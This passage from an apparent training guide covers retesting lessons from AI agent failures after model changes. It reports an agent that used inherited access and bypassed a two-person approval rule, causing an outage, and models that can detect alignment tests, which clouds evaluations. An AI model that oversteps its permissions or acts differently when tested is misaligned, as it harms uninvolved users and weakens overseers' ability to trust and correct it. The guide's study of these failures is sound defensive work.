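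But a type of failure can recur in a form that nobody who studied the old case would recognize. Wang and colleagues describe several systems that did things their users hadn't asked for or had forbidden. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for a journalist, who could have ended the conversation. In 2025, Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's access while fixing a bug, bypassed a rule that two people must approve such changes, and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. The people who lost the service had never dealt with the agent. Someone who had studied only the chatbot case probably wouldn't have predicted the outage.

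Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can notice, stop and undo depends heavily on how they have deployed the agent, and not only on the model. That supports putting lessons about set-up near the top. The study doesn't establish how often each type recurs from year to year, because it compares levels of autonomy, not years. Yearly counts from public catalogs would also be a poor guide to recurrence because of how cases are added to those catalogs.

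Most cases will contain lessons from more than one level. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, found that 82% of documented failures of agents in real use involved more than one of four layers: the single agent, groups of agents, the people supervising them, and the company's whole fleet. These layers differ from the three levels of lesson, and the finding calls for some caution because it supports the paper's own framework. Still, it fits the Mythos 5 incident, where a quirk, two tendencies and several set-up weaknesses all played a part. A facilitator should therefore label each lesson separately, because she may have to retire one and keep the rest.

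### When to retire or retest a case

A workable rule would treat the three levels differently whenever the company changes models.

| Lesson | When the model changes | When to retire the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Quirk | Retest it on the new model | The new model passes and nobody in the company uses the old one |
| Tendency | Keep teaching it, and retest it in the company's own set-up | Several models in a row pass, from more than one developer |
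| Set-up weakness | Keep teaching it, and recheck any barrier that a more capable model might get around | The company no longer runs anything with that weakness |

Lessons about set-up also need checking when the company adds a tool, widens a permission or hires a new supplier, even if the model stays the same. Vendors can update a model without much notice, so the company should also run important retests on a schedule, perhaps twice a year.

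A short retest can miss rare failures, just as a small sample of logs can. After 20 clean, independent runs, an agent's true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. Lowering that limit to about 1% takes 300 clean runs. Few companies can do that many for every lesson, so they should start by retesting for failures they couldn't undo, such as mistaken payments and deletions.

Even 300 clean runs may be misleading if the model can tell it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while Anthropic's later models did so much more often. The later models also behaved better, but the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement is real. A deployer should make retests look like ordinary work, then read a sample of logs after launch, because users leave many failures unreported.

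She should also retest the remedy. For the bus company, that means trying to send a request through the dummy link, and giving each new model more passengers than seats to see whether it reports the problem or keeps looking for a way around it.

Newer models may have fewer error patterns simple enough to teach, so a company's lessons about specific quirks could go out of date faster than it can replace them. Participants can still use old cases to practice finding causes, even if the model no longer exists, provided the facilitator tells them which lessons are out of date and leaves those out of any test of their predictions.
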